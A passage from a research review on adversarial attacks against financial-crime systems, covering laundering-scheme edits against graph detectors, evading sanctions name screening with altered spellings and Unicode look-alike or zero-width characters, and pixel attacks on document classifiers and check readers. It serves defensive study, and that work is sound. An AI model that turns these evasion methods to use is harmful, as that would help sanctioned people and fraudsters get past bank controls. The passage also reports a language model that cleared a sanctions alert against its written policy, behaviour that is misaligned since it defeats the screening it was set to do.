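Heijmans and colleagues recalculated the attack for each defended model, which makes the result more convincing than a test with old examples. But the type of attack stayed the same. They note that a model trained only on rerouted payments may remain vulnerable to changes in amounts or times, and they did not test new accounts either.

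### Adding accounts

A launderer can open a new account to add a step between two existing accounts or to divide a large flow among several receivers. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes on IBM's simulated data. A language model proposed edits to laundering schemes that could insert intermediary accounts, split or merge accounts, and adjust amounts and times. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for edits that lowered a detector's performance.

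The edits reduced a graph network's average precision from 0.638 to 0.512, and XGBoost's from 0.376 to 0.328. Edits that the language model made without feedback from a detector lowered the graph network's score to 0.538 but raised XGBoost's to 0.401. Edits guided by a tree ensemble had the largest effect, lowering the graph network's score to 0.430. An attacker might therefore weaken the graph network considerably without having access to it.

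This contrasts with the competition on payment histories, where attacks designed for tree ensembles barely affected neural networks. One possible reason is that these edits change the whole laundering scheme, so they remove patterns that both types of model rely on. Chen and colleagues were building a harder test dataset, not attacking a model already in use, and the detectors were probably trained on edited schemes too. Their figures therefore aren't directly comparable with the rerouting results.

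*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) studies groups of fraudsters who add new points to a network to make their existing ones look harmless. Its data covers fake news articles, spam reviews and medical insurance claims, but not payments. The attack, MonTi, chooses the details and connections of all the new points at once, so that they can reinforce each other. The attacker sees the original network and some of its labels, but tests the new points on a standard graph neural network as a stand-in for the target. The targets were three graph neural networks designed for fraud detection. The table shows the share of fraudulent items they missed before and after the attack.

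| Detector | News articles | Reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48% → 88% | 30% → 56% | 16% → 19% |
| PC-GNN | 56% → 89% | 59% → 94% | 16% → 20% |
| GAGA | 22% → 41% | 28% → 30% | 16% → 27% |

The attack was weakest on insurance claims, the only financial data of the three, even though it could add proportionally more new points there. But when the surrogate and the target were the same kind of standard graph network, the attack raised the share of missed insurance frauds from 28% to 99%. Success against a standard model was therefore a poor guide to success against a specialised fraud detector.

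Larger groups benefited more from the attack. For news articles, CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 55% to 99% when a group and its direct connections had more than 1,000 members, but only from 48% to 59% when they had ten or fewer. Larger groups could also add more points, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of group size from the effect of adding more points.

Choi and colleagues limit the number of additions but don't penalize the attacker for each one. A fake review is easy to write, but opening a bank account requires identity checks, so a launderer needs a false identity, a company or a mule who will lend a name. Each new account holder could keep the money or talk to the police, and each account creates records that link the group. Anyone who opens accounts with false papers or knowingly passes on stolen money may also commit a further offence. Heijmans and colleagues accordingly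 treat opening new accounts as a stronger assumption than rerouting and leave it for future work.

### Evidence from cryptocurrency

On a public blockchain, anyone can create a new address for free and without identification. An attacker can also see every payment, which makes full knowledge of the network much more realistic than at a bank. *Hide and Seek* (Wen, Fang and colleagues, 2023) was one of the early studies of how phishing accounts on Ethereum could hide from detectors that use the payment network.

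Hiding an account's own features may have little effect if a model can still classify the account from its neighbours. *Facilitating Feature and Topology Lightweighting* (2024) removed the 20 most important of 29 features from Ethereum accounts. The accuracy of the graph networks fell by only 1% to 2%, probably because information from neighbouring accounts made up for some of the loss. However, this attack did not give features misleading values or change the connections between accounts.

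Results from Bitcoin data need particularly careful interpretation. The widely used Elliptic dataset has 203,769 transactions, linked by arrows that show how bitcoin moves between them. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) reports that a graph network did better on this dataset with randomly shuffled arrows than with the real ones. If the real connections don't help a detector, its resistance to rerouting is weak evidence about how a model that depends on them would perform. The dataset also includes 71 precomputed summaries of neighbouring transactions, so even a model that doesn't read the arrows receives some information about the network.

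### What the launderer is assumed to know

The rerouting attack is white-box, and the attacker also knows every payment in the network and which ones are illicit. A real launderer knows which of their own payments are illicit but sees only the accounts they control or can get information about. The experiment also treats all criminal accounts as if they worked together. In the IBM data with more laundering, a payment can go to any of 6,357 such accounts, even though the simulation includes separate criminals who would have no reason to trust each other with money. Some of these accounts may have done nothing except receive an illicit payment.

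These assumptions make the loss of up to a fifth a pessimistic estimate for rerouting alone. The loss could be larger if launderers also change amounts and times or open accounts. Launderers already split large transfers and use intermediaries, and they can do both without computing gradients.

Simulated data make all of these figures harder to apply to a bank. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023) emphasises the one real advantage of such data, which is that every laundered payment has a correct label, whereas much real laundering is never detected. But results depend heavily on the choice of simulator. Chen and colleagues trained the same type of graph network on several simulated datasets, and its average precision was 0.99 on one called SAML-D, 0.64 on IBM's and 0.29 on their own. They argue that older simulators insert laundering from a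 small set of templates, which models learn to recognise, so tests on their data exaggerate how well a detector would cope with launderers who adapt.

The IBM data also cover payments across about 20,000 banks. A real bank normally sees only payments that enter or leave its own accounts. If A and C bank elsewhere, B's bank sees payments 1, 2 and 3 but not payment 4. Its model therefore can't detect that the money returns to A, even when no one is attacking the model.

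## Misspelled names and altered text in screening

Sanctions screening usually starts from a name, so it can work on one payment or one new customer without any history. The software compares the names in the record with every name and alias on the sanctions lists and scores each pair for similarity. A score at or above a threshold raises an alert. An analyst then checks details such as the date of birth and either clears the alert or passes it to an investigator. To evade screening, a listed person needs a version of the name that scores below the threshold but that the bank still accepts.

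### How a name gets its score

The simplest measure is edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. A common way to turn it into a score is

similarity = 1 − edits / length,

where the length is that of the longer name. Suppose the invented name Marta Kovrin is on a list. It has 12 characters, including the space.

| Name in the record | Who it is | Edits | Similarity | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 |
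|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Kovryn | The listed person | 1 | 0.917 | Alert | Alert |
| Marta Covryn | The listed person | 2 | 0.833 | No alert | Alert |
| Maria Kovlin | Someone else | 2 | 0.833 | No alert | Alert |

Lowering the threshold to 0.80 catches Marta Covryn, but it also flags Maria Kovlin, whose name has the same score and who has no connection to the list. Replacing one of the 11 letters gives 275 possible spellings, and replacing two gives another 34,375. Most of these aren't real names, but at a bank with millions of customers, some will be the names of real customers.

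The 0.85 threshold is also stricter for short names. A 20-character name can differ by three edits and still raise an alert, while one edit to a six-character name lowers its score to 0.833, which is too low to raise one.

Jaro-Winkler, another common measure, counts the characters that two names share in roughly the same places, deducts for any that are out of order, and adds a bonus if the names begin alike. Marta Covryn shares ten characters with the listed name, all in order, so the basic score is (10/12 + 10/12 + 10/10) / 3 = 0.889. The shared opening "Mart" raises it to 0.933. That score would trigger an alert at a threshold of 0.85, but so would Maria Kovlin's score of 0.922. A bank therefore can't use a threshold chosen for one measure with another.

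Phonetic matching converts names to codes that represent their sound, so Kovrin and Kovryn get the same code. Token methods compare names word by word and ignore word order. Banks call all such approximate methods fuzzy matching. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) reports that the search tool of OFAC, the US sanctions office, combines edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and phonetic matching.

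### Regulators' tests with altered names

The best evidence on working systems comes from regulators that gave banks test names to run through their own software. Finansinspektionen's *In-depth analysis of banks’ systems for sanctions screening* (2024) describes a Swedish test in which 19 banks screened 5,000 names from the UN and EU sanctions lists, first spelled as listed and then altered. The table shows the average share of names found, alongside results from similar tests at 75 institutions in other countries.

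| Screening of | Sweden, exact names | Sweden, altered names | Elsewhere, exact names | Elsewhere, altered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 86.3% | 63.9% | 95.8% | 89.5% |
| Transactions | 96.1% | 88.4% | 95.6% | 89.4% |

The Swedish customer-screening systems found between 5.0% and 96.1% of the altered names. Four of the banks with the weakest results used the same product, and they objected that it needed first and last names in separate fields, which the test file didn't provide. These four banks' systems found only 55.5% of the exact names. The drop of about 22 points between exact and altered names is therefore a better guide to the effect of spelling than the 63.9% figure.

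Finland's regulator, FIN-FSA, had similar results when it tested 17 firms for its *Thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026). The test removed or replaced letters in some names and changed some dates of birth. Only seven firms did well in customer screening and five in transaction screening. The regulator warned that people could use small spelling differences to get around such systems. In Latvia, Latvijas Banka's *Guidelines for establishing and maintaining effective sanctions screening system* (2024) reports deficiencies at all 22 institutions tested, although most of their systems were effective overall.

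*Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports on the regulator's own tests, in which 90% of the alerts for exact names identified the right party, compared with 75% for slightly altered names. These percentages cover only the alerts raised, so they don't measure how many names raised no alert.

According to the FCA's list of causes, some systems excluded one-word names or names containing digits by default, and some failed on names that exceeded a character limit. Titles also lowered scores below the threshold. In the example above, adding "General" and a space to "Marta Kovrin" takes eight edits and produces a 20-character name, so the similarity falls to 0.6. A token method that ignores extra words would avoid this. The FCA also describes a retail bank whose phonetic and spelling rules didn't recognise legitimate variants of a designated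 person's name, so it processed payments after the designation.

The regulators applied prepared alterations and didn't search for the spelling that would work best against each system. An attacker who could see the scores might find much more effective spellings. But a listed person normally can't see the scores, and an attempt that raises an alert may lead the bank to freeze the account.

### Language models as name matchers

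Allen and Hatfield, who work at the US Federal Reserve, tested whether language models can tell altered names from merely similar ones. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four others: an identical string, an unrelated one, a variant that should match and a similar one that shouldn't. "Havin Bank Ltd", for example, should match "Havin Bank Limited", but "Haven Banking Co." should not. GPT-4o, which was not among the models tested, helped to write the variants. Each model scored the resulting 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

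Four large language models raised 92% fewer false alerts than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches, averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95. Four smaller models found as many matches and raised 80% fewer false alerts. Part of the language models' advantage came from recognising abbreviations. They found 40% more matches than the average fuzzy method on the raw text, but only about 17% more after Allen and Hatfield cleaned the text and replaced terms such as "ltd" with full words.

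The large models took about three minutes for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade in which fuzzy matching rejects pairs that score below 45, accepts those above 98, and passes only the rest to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% without reducing accuracy. However, if an altered name scores below 45, the cascade rejects the pair without checking it with the language model.

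The test left out the hardest names to match. It included no names of individuals, and all the names came from countries that use the Roman alphabet, whereas the most common source languages on OFAC's lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 755,540 pairs of real records from many countries and scripts. Analysts judged two-thirds of the pairs, and the rest were matched automatically. A rule-based matcher had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 91.3%, and the best language model, GPT-4o, scored 99.0%. The gain came entirely from fewer false matches, since GPT-4o missed 0.9% of the true matches and the rules missed 0.6%. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, missed about 8%. The language models' errors mostly involved names written in different scripts and small differences in dates. Smith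 and colleagues explicitly leave deliberate evasion out of scope.

OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a shift from matching names to matching on context, as friends do when they identify someone by school or a past relationship. A changed spelling should matter less with this approach, but only if the first search still retrieves the right entry from the list.

### Correct spellings that the search misses

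A listed person may not need to misspell their name to evade screening, because a bank may already spell it differently from the sanctions list. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, built 1,200 synthetic customers from people on the UK and EU lists and wrote their names as a Turkish bank might record them, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Huyut then searched for them using fuzzy matching with a threshold of 85 out of 100. A second version of the search added embeddings, which a language model computed for every listed name, including names in their original script.

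| Name on the customer record | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name, alias, or changed word order | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69.0% | 74.0% |

Typing errors barely affected the search, but it missed nearly a third of the Arabic-origin names written in ordinary Turkish spelling. The typing errors changed one or two letters, while a different spelling system can change several letters and how the name is split into words.

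Huyut then had three open-weight language models review the alerts in place of an analyst. A written policy allowed them to clear an alert only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the one on the list or the name was really a different one. For every 1,000 customers screened, the models sent 0.6 to 16.9 innocent people to an investigator, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule that checked only the date of birth. But the models also cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people the search had flagged.

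Huyut had preregistered a safety test, which a model would pass if it could be shown to miss no more than two percentage points more listed people than the rule did. All three models passed at first, but Huyut then discovered that 21 of the listed people had mistakenly been given dates of birth that conflicted with the list, so the rule had been right to clear them. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed.

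The models failed for different reasons. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash mostly treated small date differences as conflicts, although the policy said not to, the same weakness Smith and colleagues found. Gemma 4 usually classified names with typing errors or reordered words as different names. Qwen3.8 Flash-Next often assessed the name and date correctly but cleared the alert anyway. Huyut recommends leaving the date check to a rule and having people review a sample of the cleared alerts. The first search still missed more listed customers than the models did, and the 6.9% it missed never reached a model.

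### Look-alike and invisible characters

Some changes to a name are invisible to a person. Computers store each character as a number under a standard called Unicode. The Latin letter a is number 97, and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it is number 1072. Replacing both a's in Marta Kovrin with the Cyrillic letter counts as two edits and lowers the similarity to 0.833, but the name looks the same on screen. Unicode also has zero-width characters, which take up no space, and control characters that change the display order of text.

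*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) tested such changes on models for translation, sentiment analysis and abusive-comment detection, among other tasks. A single change could seriously weaken a vulnerable model, and three were enough to break most of them. In one example, an abusive comment's toxicity score fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. In another, the screen showed "Send money to account 1234" because a control character reversed the stored digits, 4321, and the translation gave the account number as 4321. Commercial services from Google and Microsoft were also vulnerable.

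None of these was a sanctions-screening system. The closest test to a name search is in *Boosting Big Brother*, in which Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used altered text to manipulate results on Google, Bing and an open-source search engine. *Fall of Giants* (2021) mentions a criminal use of the technique, a 2018 phishing campaign that put zero-width characters in web links to get past Microsoft's email filters. The published accounts of the regulators' tests don't mention look-alike or invisible characters, so nobody outside the banks and their suppliers knows how many screening systems would miss them.

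The attacker also has to get the characters into the bank's records. That is possible when a customer pastes a name into an online form, but not when a clerk types it from a passport. Some payment formats accept only basic Latin letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.

Banks can undo many of these changes with text normalisation, which converts different ways of writing the same text into one. *Data interference* (2025) describes Unicode's four standard forms of normalisation, which are based on two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different ways of storing the same character, such as é as a single character or as an e plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence also covers variants such as full-width letters. The table shows what compatibility normalisation removes.

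| Change | Removed by standard normalisation? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| é stored as two characters | Yes | – |
| Full-width or decorative letters | Yes | – |
| Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one | No | A table of look-alikes |
| Zero-width character | No | Deleting such characters |
| Control character that reorders text | No | Rejecting the text |
| Ordinary misspelling | No | Fuzzy matching |

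For the third row, *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020) points to the Unicode Consortium's database of look-alikes, which software can use to convert each set of them to one character. Deleting every non-Latin letter would not work, because each deletion leaves a gap that counts as an edit. Boucher and colleagues also suggest turning the text into an image and reading it back with OCR, so that the model receives what a person would see. They caution that no defence suits every system. Persian, for example, uses a zero-width character in ordinary spelling.

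Normalisation has to cover every component that reads the text. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list look-alike and zero-width characters among the ways to attack language models in financial workflows. They attribute the weakness to systems normalising text and splitting it into pieces inconsistently. A bank that normalises names for its fuzzy search but gives a language model the raw record would still be exposed to these attacks.

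### Replacing ordinary words

Models that classify whole sentences can also fail when every character is normal. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that used tweets from 2014 to 2016 to predict whether a share price would rise or fall. The attacker couldn't edit other people's tweets, so the attack copied a relevant tweet, replaced one word with a near-synonym and posted the result as a quote tweet. In one case, replacing "filled" with "exercised" in the phrase "expected to be filled in" changed the prediction from a rise to a fall.

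The attack had full access to the models and reversed 12% to 20% of the predictions that had been correct, while random changes reversed 5% to 12%. In a simulation, an investor who started with $10,000 and followed one model's predictions for two years lost about a quarter of the money without the attack and $3,200 more with it. But even the best models at the time were right only about 60% of the time, and predictions that uncertain are probably easier to reverse than those of a model that sorts payslips from bank statements.

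## Attacks on document-type classifiers and check readers

Many document classifiers use only the image of the page, because letters, invoices and forms differ in layout even when the text is too small to read. These models are smaller and faster than those that run OCR first, which suits a bank that receives many documents. An attacker can also change far more of the input than with a payment model, since a customer who uploads a file can alter every pixel.

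Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, tested two image-only classifiers, EfficientNet and ResNet, under nine attacks. The researchers work at the French bank Crédit Agricole but used a public collection, RVL-CDIP, of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letter, invoice and form. They reduced the pages to 240 by 240 pixels and attacked 1,000 from the test set.

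An attack succeeded if the model put the page in any wrong category. This is easier than steering the page into a chosen category, and probably less useful to a criminal. A misfiled payslip may only delay a loan application, and an applicant who wants to mislead the lender would gain more by changing what the payslip says, for instance by forging one with generative AI.

### Small changes to every pixel

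Six of the nine attacks use the model's gradient. They consist of three methods, each run once with a limit on the change to any one pixel and once with a limit on the total change. The table shows the results for the per-pixel limit, with a perturbation budget of 0.02 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. FGSM takes a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes 20 short steps and is close to PGD. The momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries over part of each step's direction to the next.

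| Network | Defence | Accuracy, no attack | FGSM | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | None | 90.8% | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet | Greyscale | 90.8% | 26.2% | 76.9% | 16.8% |
| EfficientNet | JPEG compression | 86.8% | 17.6% | 78.8% | 6.7% |
| EfficientNet | Adversarial training | 89.0% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| ResNet | None | 89.0% | 25.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| ResNet | Greyscale | 89.0% | 26.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
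| ResNet | JPEG compression | 86.1% | 34.2% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| ResNet | Adversarial training | 87.3% | 85.0% | 84.3% | 84.4% |

Without a defence, the two iterative attacks caused almost every page to be misclassified. In a 2022 poster, Fronteau, Paran and Shabou reported accuracy below 1% with half this budget.

The first two defences change the image before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including some of the attacker's changes. The greyscale defence removes colour. The pages are already grey, but both networks take three colour values per pixel, and an attack can change each value separately. If it adds 0.02 to the red and green values and subtracts 0.02 from the blue, averaging the three leaves a change of less than 0.007.

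For adversarial training, the researchers used BIM to attack every training page again in each pass through the data. This lowered accuracy on ordinary pages by less than two points and was the only defence that worked for both networks.

### Attacks designed around the defences

An attack designed to get past the greyscale and JPEG defences would almost certainly lower the highest accuracies measured with them. On EfficientNet with JPEG compression, FGSM cut accuracy to 17.6% in a single step, while BIM cut it only to 78.8% in 20 steps with the same perturbation limit. A longer search within the same limit should do at least as well as a single step, so BIM must have missed harmful changes. The 78.8% therefore reflects BIM's weakness more than the model's robustness, and the 6.7% accuracy under MIM is a better guide to that robustness.

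The greyscale defence shows the same pattern on EfficientNet, and an attacker who knows about it can get around it by changing all three colour values equally. Adding 0.02 to each raises their average by 0.02, so averaging does not reduce the change. Compression is harder to get past, but *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos, 2025) presents an attack whose changes survive it. The attack outperformed earlier ones of this type at the same size of change.

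The results for adversarial training are more convincing, because all three attacks left accuracy at nearly the same level. However, BIM also produced the training examples, and the other two attacks are closely related to it. Fronteau and colleagues describe no attack designed to defeat the adversarially trained models. *Robust image classifiers fail under shifted adversarial perturbations* (2025) found that image models that resisted ordinary FGSM became vulnerable when the attack transformed its changes before adding them to the image. A better attack with the same budget could therefore lower the trained EfficientNet's accuracy below the reported figure of about 88%.

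### Attackers without access to the model

SPSA, one of the remaining attacks, estimates the gradient from the model's scores and took 40 times as long as BIM to alter a page. It lowered the accuracy of the undefended EfficientNet to 2.5% and that of ResNet to 39.7%, while the adversarially trained versions stayed at 88.0% and 85.1%. The paper gives the budget as 0.02 in one place and 0.10 in another, so these figures are hard to compare with those in the table. SPSA also made the pages darker and blurrier, which a reviewer might notice.

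The last two attacks rely on transfer from one network to the other. With a budget of 0.02, the undefended EfficientNet still classified about 84% of the pages correctly and ResNet about 81%. The effect was weak partly because networks of different design have different gradients, so a change that greatly reduces one network's accuracy may have little effect on the other's.

The choice of surrogate probably also weakened the attack. Fronteau and colleagues generated the examples using adversarially trained networks, which resist changes of this size, so most of the examples presumably failed on the surrogate too. With a budget of 0.10, the accuracy of undefended models fell by up to 36 points, while that of adversarially trained models fell by less than four points. The attacker in this test also had the target's training data.

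JPEG compression made the transfer attacks more harmful. EfficientNet's accuracy with compression fell from 86.8% to 72.0% at a budget of 0.02, about twice the loss of the undefended network. A bank that compresses uploads to save space shouldn't count on the compression as protection.

### How the test pages differ from a bank's

The pages in RVL-CDIP come from lawsuits against US tobacco companies and date from about the 1950s to 2006. None of the 16 categories is for payslips or bank statements. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, checked the whole collection and found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong and that 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. These duplicates may make adversarial training look more effective than it is, because the model may already have trained on an attacked version of almost the same page.

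Most of the pages also carry an identification code from the litigation. A classifier given only features of these codes was right 69% of the time. A model can therefore score well by relying on marks that have nothing to do with the type of document and that a bank's documents wouldn't have.

Image-only models trained on the collection lose 16 to 28 points of accuracy on documents from other sources, even without an attacker. The gradient attacks in the table reduce the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks by only one to three points. For a bank that trained its classifier this way, unfamiliar documents could be a bigger problem than small changes to pixels.

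### A stamp on the page

An attacker doesn't have to make changes that nobody can see. In a patch attack, the changes stay inside a small area but can be as large as the attacker likes. If m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and s is the pattern of the patch, the altered page is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · s.

Pintor (2025), in *Position-Aware Stamp-Like Adversarial Attack for Document Classification*, presented at the document-analysis conference ICDAR, describes an attack that disguises an adversarial patch as a stamp. People expect to see stamps on documents, whereas a patch of random-looking colours would make a payslip look suspicious. The experiments used the RVL-CDIP dataset and varied the stamp's colour, size, shape and position. Position mattered most, so the attack repeatedly adjusts the stamp's position as well as its pattern to find where it is most effective.

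Early patch attacks on photographs placed the patch in a fixed corner or at the centre of the object. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), later attacks searched for the position and pattern together, using either gradients or reinforcement learning. If a patch on a document is disguised as a stamp and must look natural, the search is also limited to plausible positions, since a stamp that covers the net pay will attract attention even if the model is weakest there.

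Adversarial training like Fronteau and colleagues' gives little reason to expect protection against stamps. It trained the networks to withstand changes of about five grey levels, whereas a stamp can turn white paper dark blue. A bank that wanted this protection would have to include stamps in the training or test for them separately.

Later work targets models that use more than a page's appearance. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacks models that combine text, image and layout, and *Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that answer questions about a document.

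### Why black-and-white images seemed safe

The document type of a check is rarely in doubt, and the model's main task is to read the amount. Many check readers first turn every pixel lighter than some threshold white and every other pixel black, a step called binarisation.

Binarisation removes most small changes. In an image with grey levels from 0 to 255, an attack with a budget of 0.2 can move a pixel by 51 levels, so a black pixel can rise from 0 to 51 and a white one can fall from 255 to 204. Binarisation with a threshold of 128 sends them back to 0 and 255, so the reader receives the original image.

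In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) tested whether changes that a scanner might introduce would undo adversarial attacks on handwritten digits. They used 10,000 FGSM-altered images that a small neural network misread. After binarisation, the network read 99.2% of them correctly, about the same as its accuracy on unaltered digits. Shifting the images by one pixel raised accuracy to only 65%, and cropping and resizing them raised it to only 78%. They concluded that adversarial examples are not a problem for reading the digits on checks.

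The attack that Graese and colleagues tested didn't take binarisation into account, so it made changes that binarisation would undo. Their argument also holds only if the bank scans or photographs a physical object. They exempted attackers who submit an image file directly, and gave the example of someone changing the amount of a deposit into their own account. Depositing a check by phone can create this opportunity, because the image comes from the customer's device.

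### Flipping pixels along the strokes

*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) introduces SCAR, an attack on images that are already black and white. SCAR flips a few pixels from black to white or white to black rather than shifting grey levels, and binarisation leaves those flips in place.

A stray black dot on white paper is easy to see, so SCAR flips only pixels on the edge of a stroke, meaning those with at least one of their eight neighbours in the opposite colour. The result looks like a slightly rougher pen line. To choose a pixel, the attack measures how much each flip would lower the reader's confidence in the correct answer. If x′ is the current image, y the correct answer and F the confidence, the gain from flipping pixel p is

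gain(p) = F(x′)ᵧ − F(x′ with p flipped)ᵧ.

The rule is greedy: at each step, the attack keeps the best flip it finds without considering later flips. Suppose the reader reads an amount as 401 with 95% confidence. If flipping one pixel lowers this to 80% and flipping another lowers it to 93%, the gains are 0.15 and 0.02, so the attack flips the first. It then measures the gains again on the new image. It stops when the reader gives a wrong answer or the budget runs out. The budget is a fifth of the average number of pixels in one character.

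Checking every edge pixel at every step would take many queries, so SCAR first checks the neighbours of the last pixel it flipped and pixels that recently had a large gain. Good candidates tend to be close together and stay good from one step to the next. If one of these pixels has a gain of at least 0.1, the attack flips it and skips the rest.

Simple readers were easy to fool. In one test, a version of the attack without the edge rule had to flip at most seven of 784 pixels for 80% of the handwritten digits, and SCAR had to flip slightly more. Balkanski and colleagues also attacked Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR program, on 100 printed four-letter words. For about half of them, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract read a different English word.

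They also proved that some classifiers of black-and-white images are much harder to fool. In one construction, every category contains at least one image whose classification stays the same even if an attacker flips almost a quarter of its pixels. These classifiers are mathematical examples that wouldn't be useful for reading handwriting, but they show that the weakness comes from how practical check readers work and not from the black-and-white format.

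### Two readers that must agree

A check states the amount in both digits and words. Commercial systems read each with a separate model and flag the check for review if the two readings differ or if either model has low confidence.

Requiring two readers to agree is a strong safeguard against accidental errors. Suppose each reader misreads 2% of checks, independently of the other, and each misreading is equally likely to be any of ten wrong amounts. The two readers would then agree on a wrong amount for only one check in 25,000. But an attacker can push both readers towards the same wrong amount instead of relying on chance.

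The difficulty is to find an amount that both readers might accept. On an ordinary check they are so sure of the true amount that their lists of alternatives may have nothing in common. Balkanski and colleagues dealt with this in three stages:

1. Run SCAR on the digits and on the words separately to lower each reader's confidence in the true amount. Other amounts then appear in both lists.
2. Give each wrong amount the lower of its two confidence scores, and choose the amount for which this is highest. If the digit reader gives $461 a score of 0.35 and $701 a score of 0.30, while the word reader gives them 0.02 and 0.20, the attack chooses $701.
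3. Run SCAR again on both parts, now flipping the pixels that most increase confidence in the chosen amount.

The researchers licensed software from companies that supply check-reading systems to most of the major US banks. The attack made both readers return the same wrong amount for 19 of 111 checks, or 17.1%. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 25%. The system read one $401 check as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both the digits and the words.

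This is far below the nearly 100% success rate against models that read single characters, so requiring both readers to agree makes the attack much harder. A confidence threshold would have caught only some of the successes, since both readers gave the wrong amount at least 50% confidence in 76.5% of them. That percentage doesn't match a whole number of checks out of 19, but it presumably means 14 or 15.

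For these high-confidence cases, the attack flipped an average of 11.77 pixels in the digits and 14.85 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide. It needed 1,615 queries to the digit reader and 8,757 to the word reader. A customer using a banking app could not make that many queries or see the confidence scores.

The attacker therefore needs a copy of the software. The researchers bought access, which they describe as limited and expensive per query. But someone who had a copy could search for the right pixels to change without any bank noticing. Because a few suppliers serve many banks, the altered image might then work at more than one bank, although the experiment didn't test this.

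### From an image file to a paper check

Balkanski and colleagues altered the checks digitally and did not print and rephotograph them, so the 17.1% applies only to an attacker who can put an image file into the system. They argue that this is realistic for mobile deposits, because an attacker can make a phone pass a stored image to the banking app in place of the camera's picture. They did not test the attack through a banking app, and an app that straightened or resized the image before sending it could destroy changes this small.

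Printing would be a harder test. If a check is 15 cm wide and its image is 1,000 pixels wide, one pixel covers 0.15 mm of paper, so a little blur or a slight tilt of the phone could undo a flip. But larger changes can survive. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) produced a word that Tesseract still read as its opposite after printing and scanning, although the paper lists physical use among the limitations of its attack. Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues simulate the effects of printing and scanning while they search for changes in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* (2025). The simulation raised the success rate in both applications they tested, but neither was check reading.

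### Newer models

The commercial systems in the check experiment date from 2020, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the attack on newer ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*. They attacked DeepSeek-OCR, which converts a whole page to text, and could see only the text it returned. The attack changed each pixel by at most eight of 255 levels and used up to 181 queries per page. It failed on all nine pages in the main test, and attempts to make the model write a chosen phrase also failed.

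This doesn't show that a modern check reader would be safe. An attack counted as successful only if the new text had almost nothing in common with the original. Changing one digit on a page of 3,000 characters would leave the two texts more than 99.9% alike and would count as a failure, though changing one digit on a check could be worth hundreds of dollars. The attack also made far fewer queries than SCAR and had less information, since SCAR saw confidence scores.

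Agreement between readers may also be a weaker safeguard with newer models, because a single model can now read both amounts. Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, tested this at the US bank BNY with GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They selected 124 images from a public dataset in which the digits and the words give different amounts, so a correct reading would raise a flag. GPT-4.1 returned matching amounts for 9.7% of them and Claude for 4.0%. When the researchers blacked out the digits but left the words visible in the image used to read the digits, the rates rose to 71.0% and 52.4%.

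One explanation is that the models use one amount to fill in the other when it is unclear, although matching answers alone can't prove this. If so, the second reading is partly a copy of the first, and an attacker might need to alter only one of the two amounts. The researchers didn't test images with only one amount altered.

Confidence scores would not reliably reveal the problem either. In a separate test on 243 checks, some with one amount missing from the labels, GPT-4.1 gave confidence scores of about 95 out of 100 when it wrongly returned matching amounts, compared with averages of 84 for the digits and 75 for the words across all the checks. Claude's confidence in the digits was lower in the matching cases than overall.

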